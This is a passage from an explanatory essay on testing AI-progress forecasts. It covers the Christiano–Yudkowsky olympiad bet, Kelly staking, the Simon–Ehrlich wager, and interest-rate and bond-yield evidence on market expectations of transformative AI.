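Nearly all the AI forecasts above cover the period from the start of 2025 to late 2026. That period followed an acceleration and may contain another, so forecasters who expected fast progress were likely to do well. A different year could have reversed the ranking. Extending the trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index from March 2023, just before the possible plateau after GPT-4, would have predicted a gain of 12 points in eleven months. The actual gain was less than one point, so a forecast of a plateau that spring would have been more accurate.

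The questions also overlap, as the metrics in the tests for acceleration did. One change in training can make a forecaster wrong on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's tasks at once. Revenue is more independent, but it depends partly on what the models can do. Todd's five formal forecasts may therefore amount to two or three separate tests.

People may remember some forecasting errors more than others. Astral Codex Ten's list of sigmoid forecasts includes only mistaken ones, and nobody seems to have compiled a matching list of plateaus that were predicted correctly. Extending trends in computing has led to errors just as large, as with the 2018 trend in training compute. Failed forecasts of fast AI progress are also easy to find. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a prediction that a model would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by the end of 2025. The best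 score it reports is 37.2%.

Within these limits, the recent AI record favours extending the trend over predicting an imminent slowdown. It also favours the recent trend over the long-run one, but that evidence comes from a single stretch of fast growth. Farmer and Lafond made thousands of forecasts for other technologies and found that using longer records usually gave smaller errors.

### What a fair test would record in advance

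A fair test would start with a list of metrics chosen without regard to their outcomes. For each metric, the organisers would fix the version, the date and the source of the result. They would also need a rule for metrics that become unusable, as METR's time horizon might before anyone can check Cotra's forecast of 100 hours.

Forecasters would give a median and a full range, both for one year ahead and for several. Those who expect a trend break would say what kind, in which direction and how likely it is in each year. Ge and colleagues could then have given their curve a weight of, say, 20%, and its failure would have counted little against them. When forecasters give only a curve, readers have to guess how confident they are in it.

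On the same day, the organisers would calculate several extrapolations by fixed rules: no change, the long-run trend, the trend of the past two years, and a damped trend. Otherwise people could choose the baseline afterwards. For example, Cotra's forecast of 24 hours is above the 18 hours given by the long-run trend but below the 49 hours given by the recent trend.

Someone also has to publish every result, including the dull ones. State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, admirably grades its own predictions in public, and through its 2026 edition it counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The tally doesn't show whether the misses predicted progress that was too fast or too slow, and a hit rate of 48% could be good or bad depending on how unlikely the predictions were.

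Even a well-run test would take a long time. If one method is closer to the truth in 60% of comparisons, it takes about a hundred independent comparisons before that lead can usually be distinguished from luck. Twenty benchmarks that all jump when the same new model comes out provide fewer than twenty independent comparisons.

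## Turning a disagreement about trends into a bet

A fair test of forecasters requires many questions and someone to run it, but two people who disagree can start with a bet on one question. They need a proposition they assign different probabilities to, a date for settling the bet, a rule for deciding who won, and a price.

If two people assign different probabilities to an event, both can expect to profit from a bet at any price between those probabilities. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the event happens, and one person thinks the event has a 16% chance while the other thinks it has an 8% chance. If the first buys the contract from the second for 12 cents, each expects to make 4 cents.

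### Why people with opposite views find little to bet on

The hard part is usually finding a proposition to bet on. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance of a sudden jump in AI within the next twenty years, and a sceptic gives 10%. If each assumes the same chance every year, they give 7.7% and 0.5% for next year, so both expect an ordinary year. An ordinary year would favour the sceptic by only 1.08 to 1, and it would take about nine in a row to reach 2 to 1. A jump would favour the first forecaster by about 15 to 1, but neither expects one soon. If the first forecaster thinks the probability starts low and rises as AI improves, as Yudkowsky did, there is even less to bet on at first.

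Christiano wanted to collect several events that Yudkowsky considered fairly unlikely and Christiano considered very unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that he could rarely give 75% to an event that Christiano gave 25%, because the future is too hard to predict. He preferred that Christiano list many specific predictions of smooth progress, so that Yudkowsky could bet against the whole list. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) adds that they also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clean disagreement that would be settled before the end of the world.

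### The olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one disagreement, about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. In November 2021, Christiano said that an AI winning gold in 2024 would surprise him at about the 1% level. Yudkowsky then gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would win gold by the end of 2025, roughly double the figure on the forecasting site Metaculus.

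Christiano, who had competed in 2008, first put the probability below 4% for the same deadline. He went through ten years of past papers and found that solving four of the six problems had earned gold more often than he remembered. He thought a very impressive theorem-proving program might have managed it in six of the ten years, so he raised his estimate to 8%.

The terms that Christiano published in February 2022 were:

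- **Proposition:** an AI built before the contest is able to win gold in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025, under the human time limits.
- **Probabilities:** under 8% for Christiano and over 16% for Yudkowsky. Christiano later treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%.
- **Stake:** reputation. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get "1 bit of epistemic credit", meaning that observers would double the odds that he was the better forecaster.
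- **Side prediction:** Christiano gave less than 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem, normally number six. Yudkowsky gave no figure for this.

A bronze or silver medal would have earned Yudkowsky nothing, since Christiano gave that about a 20% chance.

These terms left some questions open. Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, which could include a system built after the July contest. Christiano said on Manifold's play-money prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he would have given about 10% under that looser reading. Traders there also argued about whether solving the 2024 paper with a new model would count. Christiano replied that, by then, he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

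Christiano also published rules before that contest. The developers had to fix the system in advance and submit one proof per problem, so they couldn't make a hundred attempts at the whole exam and report the best. Proofs got no partial credit. Christiano would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, and would give the company the benefit of the doubt if it made the attempt within a week.

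### The result in July 2025

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-level scores within days of the exam. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that each system solved all but the last of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, the threshold for gold. The olympiad's graders marked Google's proofs, and its president confirmed the score. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its proofs.

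The mathematician Terence Tao warned that such scores depend on the conditions. A student who gets several days, helpful hints or a choice among teammates' answers might go from missing bronze to winning gold. He declined to comment on any result unless the company had disclosed its method beforehand. Christiano's rules covered several of these conditions, and because Google's entry was officially graded, the bet did not depend on OpenAI's account. The market resolved to yes, and a commenter on Christiano's post reports that Christiano confirmed it.

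Yudkowsky therefore won on the gold medal, while Christiano was right about problem six, the hardest one. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* calls the result not very clear-cut for this reason. But Yudkowsky had not bet on problem six, so Christiano's success on it can't count against Yudkowsky.

### What one win is worth

Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16%, twice Christiano's 8%. Someone who had trusted the two equally should therefore now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, or 67%. If no AI had won gold, that person should have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84, or 52%. Christiano had raised his estimate from 4% after looking at some old exam papers. Had he not, the medal would have favoured Yudkowsky by 4 to 1 instead of 2 to 1.

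Even 67% may be too high. A commenter on Christiano's post thought that a factor of about 1.05 was more reasonable than 2, since neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano agreed that doubling was a poor rule for observers. The calculation compares two numbers that people produced in a few hours, and someone with a good general theory of AI can still give a bad number.

Christiano had said in advance that after a win he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard (sudden) takeoff from 30% to 50%. Each change roughly doubles the odds. He also said that a win would be little evidence about whether trends continue, because theorem proving had almost no trend to extend. It also wouldn't test his belief that progress is smooth in crowded, valuable fields, because few people had worked on olympiad problems and the problems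 had little economic value.

Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano wrote on Manifold that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He also thought that he had kept his estimate too low because he wanted to stay consistent, and that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the question on which Christiano looked most wrong. Anyone who chooses a bet from many possible disagreements will tend to pick the one where the other person's estimate seems most mistaken.

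Yudkowsky had described quick success at the olympiad as a sign that his view was right, and very fast economic growth before the end as a sign that Christiano's was. He called this a "pretty bare portfolio", and the medal provided only the first of the two signs.

The medal was also weaker evidence about AI than the headlines suggested. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while problem six was much harder than anything AI had solved. A comment on *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025) puts the chance of a third problem that easy at 8%. In 2022, a juror from a similar contest had warned Christiano that a specialised program could score 35 in an easy year without coming close to solving the hardest problem.

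An easy exam paper doesn't cancel Yudkowsky's win, because both estimates had to allow for one, but it does make the win weaker evidence of how capable the systems were. But Christiano had mainly feared that specialised software would win in a lucky year, whereas both companies used language models that wrote ordinary proofs. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, OpenAI's attempt came from three people who began a few months before the contest, and a trend line could not have shown whether they would try.

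A bet between two people also can't show whether both were far off. The Manifold market stood at about 40% shortly before the result. A forecaster who had given 50% in 2021 would have assigned the outcome about three times the probability Yudkowsky did and six times the probability Christiano did.

### How much to stake

If the two had bet money, each would have had to choose an amount. In 1956, John Kelly of Bell Labs worked out the stake that makes a bankroll grow fastest over a long series of bets. Someone who spends a fraction f of their bankroll on contracts at price q ends with 1 − f + f/q times the bankroll if the event happens, and 1 − f times if it doesn't. If the person believes the probability is p, the average logarithm of the result is highest when

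f = (p − q)/(1 − q)

At a price of 12%, someone who believes the probability is 16% should stake 0.04/0.88, or about 4.5%, of their bankroll. Someone who believes it is 8% should bet on the other side, where the price is 88% and their probability is 92%, and stake 0.04/0.12, or about 33%.

The stakes differ so much because one side pays 12 cents for each contract and the other pays 88. If both start with $1,000, they take opposite sides of the same 379 contracts, and end up with:

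| | An AI wins gold | No AI wins gold |
|---|---|---|
| Believer in 16% | $1,333 | $955 |
| Believer in 8% | $667 | $1,045 |

If there is a gold medal, the bettor who wins ends up with twice as much money as the loser, and otherwise the other bettor wins and ends up with 1.1 times as much as their opponent. In each case, the evidence favours the winner by the same ratio. Christiano had this in mind when he compared his epistemic credit to Kelly betting.

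The Kelly formula treats the bettor's probability as correct, which is dangerous for someone betting against an unlikely event. When Christiano still believed 4%, his Kelly stake at this price would have been 67% of his bankroll. A week later he had raised his estimate to 8%, with no news about AI, and the stake would have been 33%. If Yudkowsky's estimate had been wrong by the same four percentage points, he could have lost only 4.5% of his bankroll.

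Gamblers who doubt their own estimates often stake half the Kelly amount. Here that would reduce the 8% believer's stake to 17% and keep about 72% of the growth they expect. Even 17% seems too much to stake on an estimate based on a few hours' thought.

### Simon, Ehrlich and the choice of decade

The best-known bet about a long-run trend ran from 1980 to 1990. The biologist Paul Ehrlich expected a growing population to make raw materials scarcer and more expensive. The economist Julian Simon expected people to find new supplies and substitutes, so that prices would fall. Simon let Ehrlich and two colleagues choose the materials, and they picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten.

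On paper, they bought $200 worth of each metal in September 1980. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more than $1,000 ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less. The inflation-adjusted total fell by more than half, although world population grew by about 800 million, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

This design improves on a yes-or-no bet because the payment depends on both the direction and the size of the price change. But the result depended heavily on the starting year. Metal prices were high in 1980, a recession followed, and a producers' agreement that had held up the price of tin collapsed in 1985.

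The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later reran the bet from other starting years, going back to 1900, and found that Ehrlich's side would have won about 60% of the ten-year periods. This doesn't prove that Ehrlich's theory was right. Periods that start a year apart share nine of their ten years, so a century contains only about ten separate tests. A war or a recession can also change metal prices without changing how scarce metals are. But a side that wins about 60% of the periods still loses about 40% of them, so the result of a single ten-year bet is weak evidence about which side has the better theory.

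Bets on AI have the same problem. Someone who expected a plateau would have won a one-year bet on the Epoch Capabilities Index that began in March 2023, but someone who expected an acceleration would have won one that began in March 2024. Making several bets with different start dates and lengths, all fixed beforehand, would reduce the role of luck.

In 1995, Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon another bet, on 15 environmental and social trends. Simon declined because he wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy. Each side could have been right about its own measures, so a dispute can continue even when both sides are willing to bet.

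### Public bets on AI timelines

In April 2022, the forecasters Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu challenged people who expected advanced AI soon. They offered a list of milestones and bet that no more than one would occur by the end of 2025. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, the list included:

- a score above 80% on competition-level programming problems in a test called APPS;
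- a gold medal at the IMO, with problems that were clearly not in the training data;
- a robot that could wash dishes and put them away without breaking any, at close to human speed;
- a Tesla that made fewer than one major driving mistake per 100,000 miles.

Both men conceded in 2023, long before the deadline. Mathematics and programming scores tend to rise together, so a list like this adds less safety over a single question than it seems to. If three milestones each have a 20% chance and are independent, the chance that at least two occur is about 10%. If they always occur together, it is 20%. The robot and car milestones were less closely tied to the others, but the bet could be won without them.

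In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, azsantosk (2023) describes a smaller bet on the olympiad, made with Michael Vassar. They used the terms of a Metaculus question, without its requirement that the AI be open-source, and named a third person to decide any dispute. The results of July 2025 came well before the deadline. Vassar had asked how winning such a bet could get people to change their minds. A comment on the post suggests why it might not, arguing that research mathematics requires quite different abilities from winning an olympiad.

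Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, have an open bet, made in December 2024, on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten hard tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing a Pulitzer-quality book and making a Nobel-quality discovery. If AI can do eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Brundage would need a 91% chance of winning to break even on average, though people who bet for charity and publicity may accept worse odds than their beliefs justify.

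### What gets in the way

Long bets tie up money, so traders may leave a contract alone even when its price looks wrong. Suppose someone had bet against the olympiad medal in February 2022 at 88 cents and believed there was a 92% chance of winning. The expected gain would be 4.5% over almost three and a half years, or about 1.3% a year, and a savings account could easily pay more. One trader who pushed the Manifold market from 58% down to 40% thought the bet was a bargain but complained that it would lock up the money, and anyone who held that position to the end lost. Low-probability events in the distant future can therefore stay overpriced, and a market price of 12% may partly reflect traders' reluctance to tie up money.

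The loser may also fail to pay. In the example with a price of 12 cents, a 10% chance of default cuts each side's expected gain by about a third. Depositing both stakes with a third party prevents this, but ties up even more money. Staking reputation avoids both problems, but works only if people remember what each side said.

Unclear rules can spoil a bet even when both people are willing to settle it honestly. A separate Manifold question, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, required reliable publications to report the result within a month of the 2025 contest. A system built before July and announced in November could have counted under Christiano's rules but not under these. Detailed rules reduce such disputes, but they also narrow the claim being bet on. The two men based their terms on the IMO Grand Challenge, which required developers to publish the AI's code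 before the contest. Yudkowsky dropped that condition because he was forecasting AI's capabilities rather than companies' decisions about publishing.

One obstacle is that winning may be worthless, since someone who predicts that AI will kill everyone can't collect if they're right. Christiano ran into this when he offered Yudkowsky a bet on economic growth. He gave more than a 25% chance that, before 2045, automation would make the economy grow by over 10% a year for four years in a row. Yudkowsky would win once there was clearly no time left for those four years, perhaps because growth had jumped from under 10% to 50% in a year. Christiano admitted that paying out just before the end was unsatisfying. The two would also have had to agree that the end was near, probably in the middle of a crisis.

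A bet on a less extreme prediction can have the same defect. If AI makes everyone very rich, a thousand dollars will matter less to the person who bet on that outcome, so they should demand better odds than their probability alone would justify.

### Paying first, or betting often

One solution is for the person who doubts the catastrophe to pay first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

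Yudkowsky can enjoy his winnings whatever happens, but we can infer little about his beliefs from the terms. If he values money in 2030 as much as money in 2017, he breaks even at a 50% chance of catastrophe. If he discounts future money by 3% a year for other reasons, the break-even chance falls to 27%, and at 5% a year it falls to 6%. The bet is in effect a loan at 5.5% interest after inflation, so anyone who can borrow from a bank at a lower rate has no financial reason to accept it, however sure they are of disaster.

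Paying first also shifts the risk of default to Caplan, who has to trust Yudkowsky for 13 years. And the bet tests only one date. If one person gave catastrophe by 2030 a 20% chance and another gave it 1%, survival past 2030 would favour the second estimate by only 1.24 to 1, and neither person would have to change their view of 2040.

A series of short bets ties up less money and gives both people regular chances to learn. In 2021 Christiano considered eight events to which he gave a 4% chance each and Yudkowsky gave 12%. If none happened, the evidence would favour Christiano by 2 to 1. If exactly one did, it would favour Yudkowsky by about 1.6 to 1. These ratios hold only if the events are independent, and results on AI benchmarks often aren't.

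Short bets can also have clearer rules, such as settling by the value METR publishes for a named model. Manifold's users also discussed betting on the price of a long-term market a few months ahead. Such a bet pays out quickly, but it tests whether other traders will change their minds, which they may do for bad reasons.

Neither kind of short bet tests whether conclusions about the near future extend to the distant future. A bet on next year's time horizon can't test Yudkowsky's claims about AI that has far surpassed people. Similarly, someone who extends the trend could win every yearly bet until the metric levels off, but those wins would be only weak evidence about when it will level off.

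## Expressing a view on trends through investments and plans

Investors can act on a forecast without finding an opponent or agreeing on the proposition to bet on, by buying or selling an asset whose price should change if the forecast comes true. People also act on forecasts when they choose careers and plan research. These choices are evidence of what someone believes, but people with quite different beliefs can make the same choice.

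### From a belief to a position

Someone who expects AI to keep growing might buy shares in the companies that supply it with chips, electricity or data centres. This pays only if growth exceeds what other investors already expect. Suppose a chipmaker's profits rise eightfold in three years, but buyers had paid a price based on a tenfold rise. The shares could easily fall even though the trend continued.

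The supplier also has to keep some of the gains. If annual solar additions grow by 25% a year while module prices fall by 10% a year, the industry's module revenue grows by only about 12.5% a year, and competition may leave manufacturers with little profit.

A forecaster who expects a trend break but doesn't know its direction has a reason to buy options. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a set date, and a put option gives the right to sell at a fixed price. Suppose a share costs $100, and a one-year call and put, both with a fixed price of $100, cost $10 each. Someone who buys both makes money if the share ends the year above $120 or below $80.

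Expecting a break soon isn't enough to make this profitable. At 0.3 breaks a year, the chance of one in the next year is 26%. If a break moved the share price by $40 in either direction and the price otherwise stayed at $100, the two options would pay about $10 on average and cost $20. The chance of a break would have to exceed 50% for the options to make money on average. The break would also have to affect the share price before the options expired, and a bend in a benchmark trend might not affect it at all.

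An investor who expects a slowdown can sell short, which means borrowing a share, selling it, and buying it back later, ideally for less. But the investor may run out of money before the price falls. Suppose a share costs $100, doubles within a year and then falls to $50. A short seller with only $100 of their own has lost all of it by the time the price reaches $200. Someone with the same forecast and more money could have waited and made $50.

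### Evergrande and the problem of timing

Christiano and Yudkowsky's 2021 exchange about the Chinese property company Evergrande also shows that foreseeing an outcome is different from profiting from its timing. Yudkowsky argued that if investors with foresight really smoothed out predictable events, they would have sold earlier and prices would have fallen gradually. He thought investors had also reacted late to Covid and to trouble in the mortgage market.

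Shorting the whole market at the start of the decline Christiano cited would have made only about 4%. Yudkowsky explained that he meant the wider swings close to Evergrande, where a trader could have made much more, but only with the right timing. If a position costs 2% of its value each month to hold, being a year early costs about a quarter of that value.

A late fall in prices is therefore weak evidence that investors did not foresee Evergrande's failure. Some may have expected it but had no profitable way to act until it was closer. But this supports Yudkowsky's wider argument, because a company that foresees powerful AI may likewise gain little by investing years before its rivals.

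### The interest-rate argument

In a post written in early 2023, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term interest rates reveal when investors expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. They started from a standard economic rule:

r = d + a × g

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), d is impatience, including the risk of death, g is expected growth in consumption, and a is how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. With d at 1% and a at 1, 2% growth implies a real rate of 3%, and 10% growth implies 11%.

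People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes interest rates up. People who expect to die soon also have little reason to save. Both a boom and a catastrophe should therefore raise long-term rates, as long as investors expect them.

At the end of 2022, the real interest rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues' model produced a rate of 5.9% using forecasts that gave transformative AI a 45% chance by 2043, and 2.8% with no chance of transformative AI. Since even the lower rate was above the actual one, they relied on the difference between the model's two rates, about three points. A 50% chance by 2027 would have added 13 points to the model's rate, while real rates in their data had never gone above 5%. They concluded that investors either gave very little weight to transformative AI within ten years or were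 making an enormous mistake.

A rough calculation shows why the model's interest rate is similar whether people expect AI to cause a boom or a catastrophe. Suppose buyers of a 30-year bond think there is a probability p that, before it pays out, AI will either kill everyone or make them so rich that an extra dollar is worthless. They will then pay only 1 − p times what they otherwise would, which raises the yearly rate by −ln(1 − p)/30. That is 0.7 percentage points if p is 20% and 2.3 points if p is 50%, whichever outcome they have in mind. In the full model, changing the chance that transformative AI causes extinction from 0% to 100% raises the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

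In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish looked for evidence on growth in inflation-linked bonds, which show the real interest rate directly. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next ten years. They got similar results for more countries by subtracting professional inflation forecasts from ordinary bond yields. However, the bond records cover only a few decades and the ten-year periods overlap, so there are few independent cases. In none of them did growth come near the 30% a year that the model assumes after a successful transition to transformative AI.

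The evidence on how the risk of death affects saving and investment comes from individuals' decisions. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people invest less when they expect a shorter life, but they don't show that bond prices respond to the risk of human extinction.

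Someone who thinks investors underestimate how much AI will raise interest rates can sell long-term bonds short, because bond prices fall when rates rise. If rates rose from 1.6% to 4.6%, the price of a payment due in 20 years would fall by about 44%. According to Chow and colleagues, Christiano has written that he held a short position in 30-year government bonds.

But a profit on this trade doesn't necessarily mean that the forecast was right. Someone who went short in January 2022 because of AI would have made a lot of money, since the 30-year real rate rose by two points that year. Chow and colleagues thought inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were much more plausible causes of the rise than AI.

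### Why investors might not move rates

One of several objections to the post *AGI and the EMH* came from a commenter who traded interest rates for a large hedge fund. (The EMH, or efficient market hypothesis, holds that prices already reflect public information.) The trader agreed that nobody in that market talked about AI causing a huge rise in growth, but didn't expect rates to reflect it even if they did, because traders rarely look more than a year or two ahead. The trader also argued that if rates rose now because of a boom ten years away, the damage to today's economy would lead the Federal Reserve to push them down again.

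The trader also expected most of the gains to go to rich people, who save a large share of extra income, and this saving would lower interest rates. Chow and colleagues had already argued in the post that asset prices depend mostly on wealthy investors, so those investors' wish to spend more now would matter most. Chow and colleagues also doubted that an economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everyone.

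Unequal gains can even raise interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI takes over people's work, and households that are richer when this happens control more of the new AI labour. Households therefore compete to build up wealth beforehand, and one-year interest rates reach 10–16%, compared with about 3% without that competition. How unequal gains affect rates depends on how people expect AI's owners to divide those gains.

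Other commenters pointed out that the bond market is partly segmented. Banks and pension funds hold many government bonds because regulations effectively require them to, so a forecast about AI wouldn't lead them to sell. Chow and colleagues answered that government bonds are among the easiest assets to trade, and that some prominent investors were already thinking about advanced AI. For example, Masayoshi Son had raised $100 billion for SoftBank's Vision Fund on the premise that superintelligence would arrive by 2047. The commenters did not settle how much money it would take to move interest rates.

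Yudkowsky objected that traders, like private bettors, can't collect their winnings if humanity goes extinct. They can profit only if other traders become convinced while there is still time to spend the money, and he didn't expect that to happen. A trader who is wrong gets fired. On this view, low rates show only that traders don't expect others to become convinced soon. A commenter replied that AI would probably speed up growth or cause smaller disasters first, which would raise rates in time for someone to profit.

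That reply works if progress is gradual, so low rates are better evidence against an early start to Christiano's gradual scenario than against Yudkowsky's sudden one.

Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could foresee how rates would react. In early 2020 Wei Dai, a contributor to the same online circles, made large profits from put options by betting that people would soon notice Covid and expect bigger price swings. Dai had to predict only one simple reaction, but Yudkowsky didn't think anyone had predicted that a crash would follow, then an even steeper recovery after the Federal Reserve acted, and then high inflation.

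Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" covers different things. If AI mainly brings new goods, such as cures for diseases, people might save more now to buy them later, even though they expect to be richer.

### Bond yields around model releases

A direct test is to see how bonds react to AI news. In the July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi compared US government bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point on average and stayed lower for weeks.

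To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew thousands of random sets of dates, keeping the number in each year the same. After allowing for the many bonds tested, they found that the probability of such a large change arising by chance was about 4% when they compared yields 15 trading days before and after a release, and 13% with 30 trading days on each side. These windows overlap heavily because 16 of the 30 release dates fell in 2025. However, they had found a change in the same direction in an earlier version that used only releases from 2023 and 2024.

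They also divided the releases by whether forecasters on Metaculus then moved their median date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which the date moved earlier. Bond investors therefore seem to react to AI, contrary to the hedge-fund trader's impression, but yields moved in the opposite direction to what Chow and colleagues' argument suggests.

In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, where a is 2, the fall in r caused by an average release can be explained by either a 0.049-point fall in expected yearly growth or a 0.098-point fall in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance). The second figure is twice the first because the formula multiplies growth by 2.

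Yields could also have fallen because good news about AI shifted wealth towards people who save more, or made the US government more likely to repay its debts. Howard Kung and James Paron, who worked on the second explanation, contributed to *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, which questions whether falling yields mean that investors expect less growth.

A follow-up, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields again fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This difference is hard to explain by the pace of AI progress alone.

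### Rates and share prices in late 2026

The yield on 30-year US government bonds was 5.234% on 25 November 2026, up 0.59 percentage points in a year, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.234%* (2026). Because this yield includes expected inflation, the increase doesn't by itself show that investors have begun to expect transformative AI, although Chow and colleagues would predict a rise like this if they had. *US-Staatsanleihen* (2026), an article for German private investors, subtracted core inflation of 3.3% from a ten-year yield of 4.9% to estimate a real yield of about 1.6%.

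The ten-year real rate at the end of 2022 was also 1.6%. The comparison is rough, because the earlier figure came from inflation-linked bonds and the later one uses past inflation. If investors expected inflation to average 2.3% over the next ten years, the real yield would be 2.6%.

Even an exact measurement of a rise in interest rates wouldn't identify a single forecast. A rise of 0.7 percentage points could reflect a 20% chance of extinction within 30 years, a 20% chance of extreme abundance, or, if a is 1, certainty that growth will be 0.7 points faster. It could also have causes unrelated to expectations about AI. *US-Anleihen* (2026) quotes a strategist who blames high long-term yields on budget deficits, growing sales of government debt, geopolitical uncertainty and competition for capital from AI investment. Borrowing by AI companies could therefore raise rates even if every lender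 expected the technology to disappoint.

Share prices are no easier to interpret. At the end of November 2026, the S&P 500 stood at 7,345 and the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 at 27,041 (Tiarsmith, 2026, *Bond Buyers Are Pulling the 10-Year Treasury Yield Lower*). Earlier that month, investors had been selling AI-related shares and buying government bonds, according to *US-Anleihen*. This could mean that they expected slower AI progress, or that they expected the same progress but thought the shares were too expensive.

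Faster growth doesn't necessarily raise share prices, because it can also raise the interest rate that investors use to value future profits. A simple formula sets a share's price at its dividend divided by the difference between the discount rate and the dividend's growth rate. With a discount rate of 7% and growth of 4%, the share is worth 33 times its dividend. Suppose AI permanently raises growth by two points and, as in the interest-rate formula, raises the discount rate by a times as much:

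| Aversion to uneven consumption (a) | New discount rate | Price as a multiple of the dividend | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 50 | Up 50% |
| 1 | 9% | 33 | None |
| 2 | 11% | 20 | Down 40% |

Chow and colleagues consider shares a poor guide to when investors expect transformative AI, partly because an expected boom could raise share prices while a risk of extinction would lower them. Either expectation would raise real interest rates.

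### Holding money for when it is needed

Someone may buy AI shares without expecting AI to do especially well. Suppose a charity funds research on AI safety and thinks a dollar will do three times as much good if AI progress is fast. It can buy a broad fund that multiplies its money by 1.5 in either case, or AI shares that triple if progress is fast and lose 30% if it is slow.

If fast progress has a 30% chance, the AI shares multiply the money by only 1.39 on average. But if the charity counts each dollar in the fast scenario three times, the AI shares are worth 3.2 and the broad fund 2.4. The charity therefore has a reason to accept the lower average return, because the shares pay most when it needs money most. An investor who cares only about the average return would need at least a 35% chance of fast progress to prefer the AI shares, while the charity would need only 15%. An observer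 who knows that someone bought the shares, but not why, can't tell whether the buyer puts the chance of fast progress above 35% or only above 15%.

This reasoning fails if money arrives too late to be useful. If fast progress left only a few months to hire researchers, a dollar might do less good than it would if progress were slow. By the same logic, an employee of an AI company, whose salary already depends on AI's success, may hold assets that do well in a slowdown while fully expecting the trend to continue.

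Borrowing is another way to act on a forecast. Chow and colleagues suggested that philanthropists who expect transformative AI soon could borrow at today's rates and spend the money on AI safety now. Unlike a short position, this doesn't require other investors to change their minds. Commenters doubted that anyone would make large unsecured loans for 15 years or more. Yudkowsky said he would wait until it was even clearer that AI was close, long-term loans were available, and there was something useful to do with the money.

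### Careers and plans as stakes

In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano said he had made some money by correctly predicting large increases in AI investment. He also described a more explicit bet with his career, which was to move into practical machine learning and spend years on it "despite loving theory and thinking it's extremely important". He said people could debate whether this was a good bet, but not whether he had made one.

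A career choice has some advantages over a short position as a way to back a forecast. Christiano didn't need investors to agree with him or a price to move by a certain date, and nobody could force him to close the position. But a career choice reveals less about someone's probability than a bet at stated odds. Suppose practical skills are worth 3 if deep learning leads to advanced AI and 1 if it doesn't, while theoretical skills are worth 1 if it does and 2 if it doesn't. Moving into practical work then makes sense at any probability above a third, so someone at 40% would make the same move as someone at 95%.

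Research groups and governments also stake time and money on trends. Take an agency that wants to be able to test AI systems for dangerous abilities by the time a metric reaches some threshold. Suppose the trend reaches it in year 5, as in the earlier example, but progress may triple in speed or slow to a third. The agency could build everything for year 5. Or it could build a basic version by year 3 and finish it when the metric gets close to the threshold, which costs more because it has to do some work twice. With made-up values, where 100 is the best possible result:

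| Scenario | Threshold reached | Build everything for year 5 | Build in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trend continues | Year 5 | 100 | 85 |
| Progress speeds up | Year 3 | 10 | 60 |
| Progress slows down | Year 11 | 50 | 80 |

The first plan does badly after a speed-up because it is ready two years late. After a slowdown it is ready six years early, and the equipment goes out of date. If there is an 80% chance of a break, equally likely in either direction, the first plan averages 44 and the staged plan 73. The first plan is better only if the trend has more than about a 73% chance of continuing.

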